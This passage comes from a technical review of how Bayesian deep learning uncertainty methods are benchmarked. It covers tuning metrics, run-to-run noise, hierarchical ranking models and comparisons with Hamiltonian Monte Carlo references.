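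The metric used for tuning also affects the results. For the retinopathy task, Nado and colleagues selected models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher predicted risk than a healthy one. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong. Tuning on AUC therefore finds models that rank patients well, whether or not their predicted risks are accurate. This is sensible for screening but poorly suited to a benchmark of calibration.

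Cheng and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They selected settings by validation accuracy, and they attribute a spike in their NLL curves for the Laplace approximation to that choice. Ober and Rasmussen selected settings by log-likelihood, the score they reported. This gives each method its best chance on that score, but the same models may look worse on another.

Mukhoti and colleagues held out a fifth of the training rows for the search. On Yacht that is only about 55 rows, few enough for luck to affect which setting scores best. For the retinopathy task, Nado and colleagues chose the settings and then retrained on the training and validation images together. The final model learns from more data, but no fresh validation images remain for fitting a softmax temperature. Ashukha and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting one number on half the test set. This would be much riskier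 with many settings, because a long search would overfit the test data.

Finally, a comparison has to fix how much computation each method gets. Comparing an ensemble of five networks with a single network gives the ensemble five times the training. Few papers try giving the single network a tuning search with five times as many trials, which would take about the same computation. Ovadia and colleagues partly checked the effect of unequal computation by testing wider networks, which still did not match the ensembles.

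### Tuning in 2026

Recent practice is mixed. Cheng and colleagues tuned every method afresh instead of copying scores and included an SGD baseline, which is better practice than in much of the work that Mukhoti and colleagues criticised. But they used small grids and three random seeds, which they say was a deliberate choice to imitate practitioners who cannot run an exhaustive search. They advise such practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the posterior temperature on validation data, and only then work on the prior family.

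*A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (Amouzou and Lee, 2026) reports that researchers who use MC dropout to predict quantities across a map, such as temperature, usually tune the dropout rate at most and fix the other settings by hand. It cites a 2025 paper that fixed or hand-tuned both the dropout rate and the weight decay. The neglected settings include the number of standard deviations in a prediction interval, which directly determines its coverage, and whether the interval accounts for noise in the data. Some studies leave this noise out by computing intervals only from the spread among dropout passes.

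To address this, they look for a region of good settings instead of a single best one. They repeatedly divide the space of settings into smaller blocks, score each block's prediction intervals against those of a conventional statistical model, and keep the blocks that do consistently well. They report intervals at least as good as the statistical model's on simulated maps and on a large set of satellite measurements of land temperature. A stable region would protect against the kind of collapse that Ober and Rasmussen saw on Wine, where plausible default values ruined a good model. The result still depends on the statistical model's calibration, because a region chosen to match badly calibrated intervals would be stable but still give badly calibrated intervals.

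## Repeated runs that measure the noise in a comparison

Even when two methods are tuned equally, a second run of the same experiment gives a different score, because training starts from random weights and uses random batches, and the training rows are usually a random sample. If this variation is larger than the difference between the methods, a single run of each can easily rank them in the wrong order.

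Earlier work had measured this noise mainly for accuracy. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one kind of network on ImageNet with 50 random seeds, and the best and worst accuracies were 0.5 points apart. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that researchers widely treat a difference of that size as significant. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, separated the sources of noise on five tasks and found that the choice of data caused the most variance. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the randomness in a hyperparameter search. In their simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements and, when there was no improvement, wrongly detected one about 10% of the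 time.

### Fifty training sets at each size

In April 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested how reliable rankings of Bayesian deep learning methods are when training data are scarce. They compared a single network, MC dropout, deep ensembles, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop and conformal prediction on four UCI tabular datasets and one synthetic one. They set aside 30% of each dataset as a fixed test set. They then drew 50 random training sets from the rest at each size from 30 to 500 rows, skipping sizes too large for the dataset, and trained every method from scratch on each training set. Every network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the main score was CRPS, for which lower is better.

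They then fitted a statistical model to the scores:

yₘᵢ ~ N(μₘ + γᵢ, σₘ²)

Here yₘᵢ is the score of method m on training set i, and μₘ is the method's average score over many training sets, which is the quantity a benchmark is meant to estimate. The term γᵢ is the effect of training set i on the scores, which all the methods share because they trained on the same rows. The remaining noise has a standard deviation σₘ that differs between methods. The model is hierarchical because the averages μₘ come from a common distribution. This pulls the estimates for noisy methods towards the overall average, though only slightly with 50 runs.

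Fitting the model produces thousands of plausible sets of values for the averages. The posterior probability P(A beats B) is the share of these sets in which μ_A is lower than μ_B. Zhan and colleagues count a value above 0.95 as strong support for A and a value near 0.5 as inconclusive. The next table gives the probability that MC dropout beats a deep ensemble on CRPS.

| Training rows | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
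|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

On the synthetic data, the ensemble is almost certainly better with 30 training rows and dropout is almost certainly better with 50. On Energy, dropout leads up to 100 rows and the ensemble leads at 200. A leaderboard that averages over training sizes would hide these reversals. *Measured or Real?* (2026) found 16 reversals between settings in four other benchmarks, and pooling the settings gave a single winner for 15 of them.

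Zhan and colleagues' table shows the reversal on synthetic data, although they write that it is invisible in the mean scores. The ensemble has the lower mean CRPS at 30 rows (0.223 against dropout's 0.240), and dropout has the lower at 50 rows (0.192 against 0.206). The model also measures how far to trust these differences, which a table of single runs could not do.

On Concrete, where the probability is 0.45, the two methods are practically tied, with means of 0.423 and 0.422. With enough runs, even a tiny difference would push the probability towards 0 or 1. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem by adding a "region of practical equivalence". It counts two classifiers as equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, and reports the probability of a tie alongside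 the probability of a win. The 2026 model has no such region, so it cannot distinguish two equally good methods from two methods that need more runs.

### The minimum detectable difference

A probability of 1.00 concerns averages over many training sets. Someone who repeats the experiment once may still see the opposite order. Zhan and colleagues therefore also calculate a minimum detectable difference (MDD), the smallest true gap that would show up in the right direction in 80% of new experiments. The gap in a new experiment varies around the true gap with variance

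σ_pred² = Var(μ_A − μ_B) + σ_A² + σ_B²

The first term is the remaining uncertainty about the averages, and the other two are the noise of one new run of each method. A normal variable stays below its mean plus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time, so MDD = 0.84 σ_pred. (An appendix gives the multiplier as 1.28, which belongs to 90%, but the published results fit 0.84.)

On the synthetic data with 50 training rows, the MDD is 0.021, so σ_pred is 0.025. The observed gap between dropout and the ensemble is 0.015, or 0.6 standard deviations, so the chance that dropout would come out ahead in a new experiment is about 72%, even though P(dropout beats ensemble) is 1.00. Zhan and colleagues say that reaching 80% takes at least 200 training rows.

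Extra runs would be an easier way to raise the chance of detecting the better method. Averaging two runs of each method divides the noise by √2 and raises the chance to about 80%, and averaging five raises it to about 91%. Detection is a weak standard here because it only requires the better method to score better, and with two identical methods, a given one would score better half the time. Bouthillier and colleagues use a similar per-run probability and suggest 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful improvement.

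More training data also reduces the noise, at a rate that depends on the method. Zhan and colleagues found that the variance of CRPS falls roughly as n^(−α), with α = 0.83 for dropout and 0.49 for a single network. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes about 5 times as much data for dropout and 17 times as much for a single network. This noise in the benchmark score is separate from the uncertainty a model reports about its own predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that the reported uncertainty also often follows power laws in the amount of data.

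### Settings, test rows and failed runs

Zhan and colleagues measure noise carefully, but their ranking may partly reflect training settings rather than the methods themselves. The single network, dropout and conformal prediction all trained for 500 epochs with the same learning rate and weight decay, whether they had 30 rows or 500. The only tuning check in the appendices covers one setting of Bayes by Backprop at one training size. The dropout rate is not given.

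These settings seem not to have suited the single network. On the synthetic data, its 90% intervals contained 0.1% of the test outcomes with 30 training rows and 4.4% with 500. It had evidently fitted the training rows almost perfectly, so its noise estimate was close to zero. Its NLL exceeded a million until Zhan and colleagues set a minimum for the predicted standard deviation.

The deep ensemble's error bars came mostly from disagreement among its members. Its 90% intervals covered between 56% and 60% of outcomes at every training size, while dropout's coverage rose from 60% to 84%. Dropout may have done better on the synthetic data because it also restrains overfitting. Stopping training earlier might have changed the ranking, so some of the reversals may come from unequal tuning.

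Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee under distribution shift, which may have happened on Concrete. On Kin8nm, its 90% intervals covered 90% to 94% of outcomes, as they should, but on Concrete coverage fell from 93% with 30 training rows to 59% with 500, too large a drop to be luck. The most likely explanation is that the Concrete test rows differ systematically from the training rows. Zhan and colleagues used the last 30% of the synthetic rows for testing. If they also cut the real tables in their original order, the test set could contain different kinds of concrete. This would explain why dropout's CRPS on Concrete improved only from 0.454 to 0.405 between 30 and 500 rows, whereas on Kin8nm it improved from 0.580 to 0.251. The undecided ranking on Concrete may therefore reflect distribution shift as well as scarce data.

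The probabilities are also somewhat too confident, because the 50 runs are not independent. Two random sets of 500 rows from Concrete's pool of 721 share 69% of their rows on average. For K repeated random splits of one dataset, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of the average score as

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of one split and τ is the covariance between splits. More repetitions shrink the first term but not the second. Repetition is still worthwhile if the test rows change too. On real data, Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits could reduce the noise as much as a test set 11 times larger. Zhan and colleagues kept the test set fixed, so their probabilities apply to one particular set of test rows, of which Yacht has only 93.

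SWAG often failed on small training sets. On the synthetic data, only 58% of its runs with 30 training rows succeeded, and Zhan and colleagues left the failures out of the averages. This makes SWAG look better than it would be in practice, where a user would have to deal with the failed runs. Even so, its average of 1.399 was much worse than the single network's 0.310. SWAG's NLL at 500 rows also looks like a copying error, because it is identical to the NLL at 30 rows (2.18 ± 1.14).

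### Noise that peaks at middling training sizes

A companion paper from the same month, *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), examines the error of a single run. The researchers trained four of the methods on six regression datasets, again 50 times at each size, now with 10 to 2,000 training rows. As the training set grew, the noise for single networks and deep ensembles sometimes rose sharply before falling, as these CRPS means and standard deviations on Kin8nm show.

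| Training rows | Single network | Deep ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.65 ± 0.22 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.32 ± 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.83 ± 0.34 | 0.53 ± 0.15 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.21 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.00 | 0.19 ± 0.00 |

Dropout performs far better than an ensemble at 500 rows, but the two perform equally well at 2,000 rows. The peak stayed at 500 rows when Zhan and colleagues used only 20 or 30 of the repetitions, so a few unusual runs did not cause it.

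The next table gives the typical error of a single run, measured against the average of all 50 runs (root mean square, as a percentage of that average). Each figure is for the method's worst training size, shown in brackets.

| Dataset | Single network | Deep ensemble | MC dropout | Bayes by Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm | 40.4% (500) | 28.7% (500) | 9.7% (10) | 9.3% (10) |
| Seoul Bike | 93.6% (100) | 91.4% (100) | 16.7% (30) | 18.6% (30) |
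| Tetouan | 77.3% (20) | 80.3% (20) | 18.1% (10) | 23.6% (10) |
| Make Regression | 22.1% (10) | 25.1% (10) | 26.4% (20) | 25.1% (20) |
| Protein | 25.9% (10) | 39.4% (20) | 17.6% (10) | 560.5% (200) |

Seoul Bike covers demand for rental bicycles, Tetouan covers a city's electricity use, and Make Regression is artificial data with a nearly linear pattern. At the peak on Seoul Bike, only 5.9% of the single network's runs came within 10% of the average.

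The 93.6% figure is probably too high. This error is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the appendix gives 0.95 ± 0.48 for the single network on Seoul Bike at 100 rows, which is 51%. The same calculation gives about 50% for the ensemble, but on the other datasets it matches the published figures. Even with an error of 51%, a single run would be nearly useless.

Zhan and colleagues also report that the variance of CRPS predicts single-run error, with rank correlations above 0.96 on every real dataset. Most of this correlation follows from the arithmetic, since both quantities are computed from the same standard deviation. Predicting the error this way also saves no work, because measuring the variance requires the repeated runs.

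The 560.5% for Bayes by Backprop has a different cause. Its CRPS on Protein with 200 rows was 2.50 ± 14.09, while its scores at neighbouring sizes were around 0.5. One run that scored about 100, with the other 49 near 0.5, would produce this mean and standard deviation. In that case, no run scored close to 2.50. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and found that the scores often did not follow a Gaussian distribution, especially in time-series forecasting. The forecasting models had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. The ranking study's hierarchical model assumes Gaussian scores, an assumption that Zhan and colleagues found adequate for CRPS but only an approximation for NLL.

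### The loss function as a cause

Zhan and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in the Gaussian NLL, the loss that networks minimise when they learn their own noise level. Its gradient for the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so the network makes only weak corrections where it already predicts a large variance. If it misses two points by the same amount, but predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 at one and 2 at the other, the first point has 400 times as much influence on the mean. The network then predicts high noise in the badly fitted region and stops improving its fit there.

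Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed this on a simple sine curve. A network trained on the NLL still fitted the curve badly after ten million updates, whereas one trained on squared error learned the mean in 100,000. They proposed the β-NLL loss, which multiplies each point's NLL by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). The ratio in the example falls from 400 to 20 with β = 0.5, the recommended value, and the two points count equally with β = 1.

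In the companion paper, Zhan and colleagues tried several remedies for the single network on Kin8nm. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how closely the variance followed a smooth power law as the training set grew. The standard network had an R² of 0.16. Picking the best of ten random starts raised it to 0.58, training four times as long to 0.51, and using the β-NLL loss to 0.95. β-NLL also removed the peaks on Kin8nm, Tetouan and Seoul Bike. This is good evidence that the loss contributes, although R² measures how regular the noise is, not how large. They tested β-NLL only on single networks, so it is unknown whether it also steadies deep ensembles.

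The explanation has gaps. It assumes that the predicted variances are too large, but those of the single networks in the ranking study were far too small. The companion paper also contrasts networks that learn their own noise level with dropout networks that supposedly do not, but according to its appendix, all the methods share an architecture with a variance output. If so, dropout itself may have prevented the peaks, for example by limiting overfitting.

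The single network's mean CRPS on Kin8nm with 500 rows also differs between the two papers. It is 0.56 in the ranking study and 0.83 in the companion, although both use the same network, number of epochs and learning rate. With 50 runs per mean, the gap is about five standard errors, so some unreported difference in the setup must account for more of it than the random seed does.

Both studies used the same small network, so neither shows whether the peaks occur in larger ones. The ranking study covers only regression, but in the companion paper Zhan and colleagues also tested four binary classification datasets with the Brier score. No method had a peak on those datasets, which fits their explanation, because a classifier has no separate variance output. Single runs were still noisy. In the noisiest quarter of the combinations of method and training size, a run typically differed from the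 50-run average by 14% to 18%, compared with 6% to 8% in the rest.

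## Comparisons with a known or near-exact answer

Every comparison so far has scored forecasts against outcomes. An unsuitable prior and a bad approximation can cancel out in such a score, so even a score that is stable across repeated runs can mislead about the approximation. Separating the two requires a reference other than the test labels. Some researchers run a sampler long enough that its draws can stand in for the exact posterior. Others simulate their data, so they know the true function or probabilities in advance.

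### When the worse approximation scores better

In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compared ten methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on small artificial problems. All the methods used the same network, the same prior and the true noise level, so differences between them came from the approximation and its training. HMC ran for 50,000 iterations of 100 steps each.

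In the first regression problem, the outcome is 0.1x³ plus noise, and there are no training inputs between −1 and 1. HMC and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) predicted the same mean, but HMC's error bars widened in the gap while PBP's stayed narrow. PBP still had the better negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test inputs spread evenly from −4 to 4, at 0.25 against 0.42 for HMC.

PBP's confident line across the gap happened to be right because the true curve is almost flat there, rising only from −0.1 to 0.1. Nothing in the training data showed that the curve was flat in the gap. A quarter of the test points lie in the gap, and if the whole difference in NLL arose there, PBP gave those outcomes about twice the probability density that HMC did.

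Yao and colleagues conclude that test likelihood is a reasonable way to choose a model but an unreliable way to judge an approximation. They therefore designed a second problem whose curve varies about as much as is typical under the prior, so that good inference and good scores should go together. This problem has 80 training inputs outside the range from −2 to 2 and only two inside it.

| Method | RMSE | NLL | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval width |
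|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | 1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 1.18 | 1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) | 0.86 | 3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.90 | 6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| MC dropout | 1.45 | 5.99 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Black-box α-divergence | 1.86 | 5.41 | 78% | 6.57 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | 41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| PBP | 2.92 | 106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |

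PBP now comes last by a wide margin. The scores are a better guide here, but still not a reliable one. Black-box α-divergence, a variational method that uses a different distance measure, has a better NLL than the deep ensemble despite twice the error and far wider intervals. HMC's 95% intervals contained only 86% of the outcomes, so the reference was itself somewhat overconfident about this curve.

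Methods that can represent correlated weights came no closer to HMC than simpler ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because the posteriors in these problems lacked the kinds of dependence those methods can represent. They judged stochastic-gradient HMC the most similar to HMC, although its intervals were too wide. They relied largely on plots for this judgement, so they used only problems with one or two inputs.

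### HMC on a modern network

Izmailov and colleagues had the computing power to try the same thing on image classifiers. They used a ResNet-20 but removed batch normalisation, because it makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its batch, and the likelihood then has no clear meaning. They also replaced the rectified linear units with a smooth activation function, because HMC then accepted more of its proposals.

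The length of each HMC trajectory determines how much a new sample differs from the last. For a Gaussian with standard deviation α, the simulated particle oscillates with period 2πα. After a quarter period, πα/2, its position depends only on its random starting momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues used the prior's α, arguing that the prior mostly sets the scale of the posterior in a large network. A prior variance of 1/5 gives a trajectory length of 0.70, so each sample takes 70,248 steps at a step size of 0.00001. They ran three chains of 290 iterations, which took about 61 million passes over the training set, and kept 720 samples.

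On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews, HMC had better accuracy and NLL than a single network, a deep ensemble, mean-field variational inference and SGLD. On five of the small UCI regression tables, it matched or beat the other methods in almost every comparison. However, Izmailov and colleagues trained on 40,960 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and without data augmentation, which most practitioners would use. HMC reached 89.6% accuracy in that setting, while the single network in Seligmann and colleagues' study reached 92.5%.

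Izmailov and colleagues also used the samples to test the cold posterior effect, the finding that a sharpened posterior predicts better than the correct, untempered one. On film reviews, the untempered posterior had better accuracy and NLL than the posterior at any other temperature tested. They attribute most of the effect to data augmentation, which explains the image results more naturally than it explains a disagreement over text. Their prior variance of 1/40 for the text network may also have mattered.

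No diagnostic can prove that a sampler has converged, because the sampler may have missed a region that holds most of the probability. Izmailov and colleagues used R̂, which compares the spread of samples pooled from several chains with the spread within each chain. A value near 1 means that the chains sampled similar ranges of values. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were in different parts of weight space but made mostly similar predictions.

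### Which inexpensive methods came closest

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with HMC's in two ways. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which both give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation also counts how far the probabilities differ:

TV = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σⱼ |p_HMC(j | xᵢ) − p(j | xᵢ)|

The inner sum runs over labels and the outer sum over the n test inputs. If HMC gives two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another method gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the two methods agree on the most likely label and the total variation is 0.1. If the other method instead gives 0.45 and 0.55, they disagree and the total variation is 0.25.

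| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | TV, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | TV, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
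| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The first row shows the practical limit on agreement with HMC. One HMC chain predicts a different label from the other two on 6% of clean images and 14% of corrupted ones, so a method that uses less compute could not be expected to agree with HMC much more closely than that. Stochastic-gradient HMC with a cyclical learning rate came closest.

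The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference did, which Izmailov and colleagues take as support for a Bayesian interpretation of ensembles. Their table puts the ensemble slightly behind SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC on total variation on CIFAR-10, although they write in one sentence that it beat both.

Most surprisingly, HMC was about as accurate as a single ordinary network on corrupted images, and roughly eight points less accurate than SGLD. At high levels of corruption, the single network did better than HMC. The cyclical version of SGLD was closer to HMC than plain SGLD was, and it was also less accurate on corrupted images. Sharpening the posterior made HMC's predictions considerably more robust.

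A possible cause follows from Bayes' rule. If some combination of pixels barely varies in the training images, the data provide almost no information about the weights attached to it, and their posterior stays as wide as the prior. Noise in a corrupted image can change that combination, and networks sampled from the posterior multiply the change by arbitrary weights. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls the same weights towards zero, so the noise has little effect.

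HMC was better than the deep ensemble at detecting images from other datasets. Izmailov and colleagues used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The probability that a CIFAR-10 image got higher confidence than a house-number photograph was 0.88 for HMC and 0.85 for the deep ensemble. A specialised detector reached 0.99.

### The 2021 competition

The HMC samples made it possible to score other researchers' approximations. In a 2021 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, entrants tried to match HMC's predictions rather than the correct labels. The organisers fixed the network for each dataset so everyone approximated the same posterior. The light track used CIFAR-10, and the extended track added images of diabetic eye disease, small medical images from the MedMNIST collection, and UCI regression tables with gaps in the training data.

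An ensemble built with an early version of iVON won, and a combination of SWAG and SGLD came second. Third was an ensemble whose members were trained one after another, each on a slightly altered loss, so that each could start from the previous one and finish quickly. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists their scores. The regression column uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of predictions would have to move to match the other.

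| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 TV | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST TV | UCI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iVON ensemble | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| SWAG with SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

The margins on the image tasks were small, and the second entry was slightly closer to HMC than the winner on MedMNIST. The differences among the three were clearer on the regression tables. Even the winner disagreed with HMC about the most likely label on one CIFAR-10 image in five. This is not comparable with the 92.7% agreement in the earlier study, because the competition used a different network.

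The competition drew hundreds of submissions. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' report, notes that the winning entries all covered several separate regions of good weights. It concludes that covering several regions is important and that deep ensembles belong with the Bayesian methods. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the entries also differed in tuning and in the amount of computation used.

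Both classification scores, agreement and total variation, compare predictions one input at a time. The guide for entrants, *Getting Started*, specified a file of predicted probabilities for each image dataset, and averaging over networks to produce that file discards information about how predictions for different images are related. For example, the members of one ensemble that call the first photograph a cat might be the same ones that call the second a cat, while in another ensemble the two votes might be unrelated. If the two ensembles have the same average probabilities, their files and scores are identical. An entry could therefore match HMC perfectly on both scores and still be wrong about which predictions depend on each other.

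### Coverage and distance in regression

Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, compared 13 methods with an HMC reference on four artificial problems and generated 500 training sets for each. The networks had 2,651 to 20,501 weights.

Studies with many training sets can measure coverage more strictly. The usual figure is the share of test outcomes that fall inside the intervals from one training set. Marginal coverage also averages over training sets. Conditional coverage is how often the interval at one fixed input contains the outcome as the training set changes. Intervals can have 95% coverage on average while covering 100% of outcomes in one half of the input range and 90% in the other. Staber and Da Veiga found that the usual figure for SGLD varied widely between training sets. It was sometimes close to the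 target although the average was far below it, so a study with one training set could easily have judged the method's coverage adequate.

Most methods were run with ten step sizes. The table gives results on the first problem for the step size with the best marginal coverage (the target is 0.95) and the step size with the best Q² (1 means perfect mean predictions).

| Method | Best coverage | Q² at that setting | Best Q² | Coverage at that setting |
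|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SGLD | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Preconditioned SGLD | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| SWAG | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

SWAG's mean predictions were as good as any, but its 95% intervals held 3% of the outcomes at its most accurate setting and 20% at best. The Laplace approximation had a Q² of 0.99, but its intervals covered too many outcomes, with a coverage of 0.99. Tuning for accuracy alone would also have reduced coverage for the deep ensemble and SGLD. The best coverage column somewhat overstates how well every method does, since choosing a step size by its true coverage requires the ability to generate new training sets at will.

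To measure distance from HMC, Staber and Da Veiga used the maximum mean discrepancy. With their choice of kernel its square is

MMD² = 2E‖a − b‖ − E‖a − a′‖ − E‖b − b′‖

where a and a′ are independent samples from the method and b and b′ are independent samples from HMC. It is the distance between the two groups of samples beyond what their own spreads explain, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. They computed it for the weights and again for the predictions.

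Deep ensembles came closest to HMC in both weight space and prediction space. For the other methods, the two distances often conflicted. Larger step sizes took most methods further from HMC in weight space but often closer in prediction space. Distance in prediction space tracked coverage and accuracy better, though imperfectly, since SWAG was among the closest methods in prediction space despite its poor coverage.

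Staber and Da Veiga also tried the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which needs no HMC run, only the gradient of the log posterior, which any network provides. If it worked, it would remove the main obstacle to this kind of benchmark. But SWAG had some of the lowest (best) values, and the Laplace approximation had values between 100,000 and 10 million while predicting accurately. They point to a known weakness, that the measure barely changes when a method gives separate regions of the posterior the wrong share of the probability.

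On a problem with test inputs outside the training range, deep ensembles were again among the methods closest to HMC, but had difficulty reaching the target coverage.

### Later comparisons with HMC

Other groups have reused the published CIFAR samples instead of repeating the 61 million passes. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) used them to test ensembles of 50 networks that combine separate training runs with random components such as dropout. One of these ensembles matched the spread of HMC's predictive entropies more closely than a plain deep ensemble did. Seligmann and colleagues also used the samples, and their deep ensemble was further from HMC than the one in Izmailov and colleagues' table (0.144 against 0.115), probably in part because it had five members instead of 50.

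*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) uses HMC as the reference for much smaller statistical models, such as factor analysis with 25 data points and five features, where long chains are feasible. Its results show how much the choice of distance can matter. A classifier trained to tell samples of the Laplace approximation from HMC samples succeeded every time, the worst possible result for the approximation. On the Wasserstein distance, the same approximation was statistically tied with the best method.

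*Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) runs many short HMC chains in parallel on CIFAR-10 and compares them with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples and periodically discards the poor ones and copies the good ones. In one comparison, HMC had 90.8% accuracy and sequential Monte Carlo had 90.1%. HMC serves here as a practical competitor, with a single step per proposal, compared with 70,248 in Izmailov and colleagues' image runs. "HMC" in a results table can therefore mean either a near-exact reference or another approximation, and readers can quickly tell which by checking the number of steps per sample.

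HMC's efficiency also depends on the type of network. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) studies networks with rectified linear units, whose outputs have kinks where a unit switches on or off. HMC's steps assume a smooth surface, so they make larger errors at the kinks and the sampler rejects more proposals. Yao and colleagues used such networks, as did Staber and Da Veiga. The accept-or-reject test keeps the samples valid in the long run, and Staber and Da Veiga chose step sizes that kept acceptance above 80%, so the kinks are more a computational burden than a reason to discard their references.

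### What HMC is exact about

Even a perfectly converged sampler gives the posterior for only one network and one prior. If Izmailov and colleagues had chosen another prior variance, HMC would have sampled a different distribution, and the other methods' distances from HMC might have changed. Some of those methods also have a different target. A deep ensemble with its own weight decay or early stopping, for example, corresponds to another prior or to none, so part of its distance from HMC reflects that choice rather than poor approximation. The competition removed one such difference by fixing the networks.

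In practice, the predictions may depend on the prior less than this suggests. Izmailov and colleagues tested three families of prior on a film review dataset, and the NLL stayed between 0.304 and 0.317. They also found that a wide range of prior variances gave better results than ordinary training.

The posterior need not give the best predictions either. In Izmailov and colleagues' study, deep ensembles and mean-field inference had the best-calibrated confidence on CIFAR-10, while two stochastic-gradient samplers matched HMC's underconfidence more closely. Distance to HMC is thus the right score for testing whether an inference method works, but it matters little to a hospital choosing a classifier, particularly if its images differ from the training data.

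### Simulated regression with an exact answer

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), a review for physicists, separates uncertainty about a future observation from uncertainty about an underlying quantity, such as a parameter or a function. The first can be tested by waiting for the observation, but testing the second requires knowing the underlying quantity. Simulated data allow this second test, which real data do not, because the true value can serve as the reference.

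Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021), at Germany's national metrology institute, built regression problems in which the outcome is

y ~ N(G(x)ᵀγ, σ²)

G is a list of non-linear functions that the researchers choose, and γ is a list of coefficients. The networks receive only x and y. The reference method, or anchor, also uses G and σ, which turns the problem into linear regression with an exact Bayesian solution. With a flat prior on γ, the posterior for the true function at a new input x* is Gaussian with variance

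σ² G(x*)ᵀ V G(x*), where V = (Σᵢ G(xᵢ)G(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹

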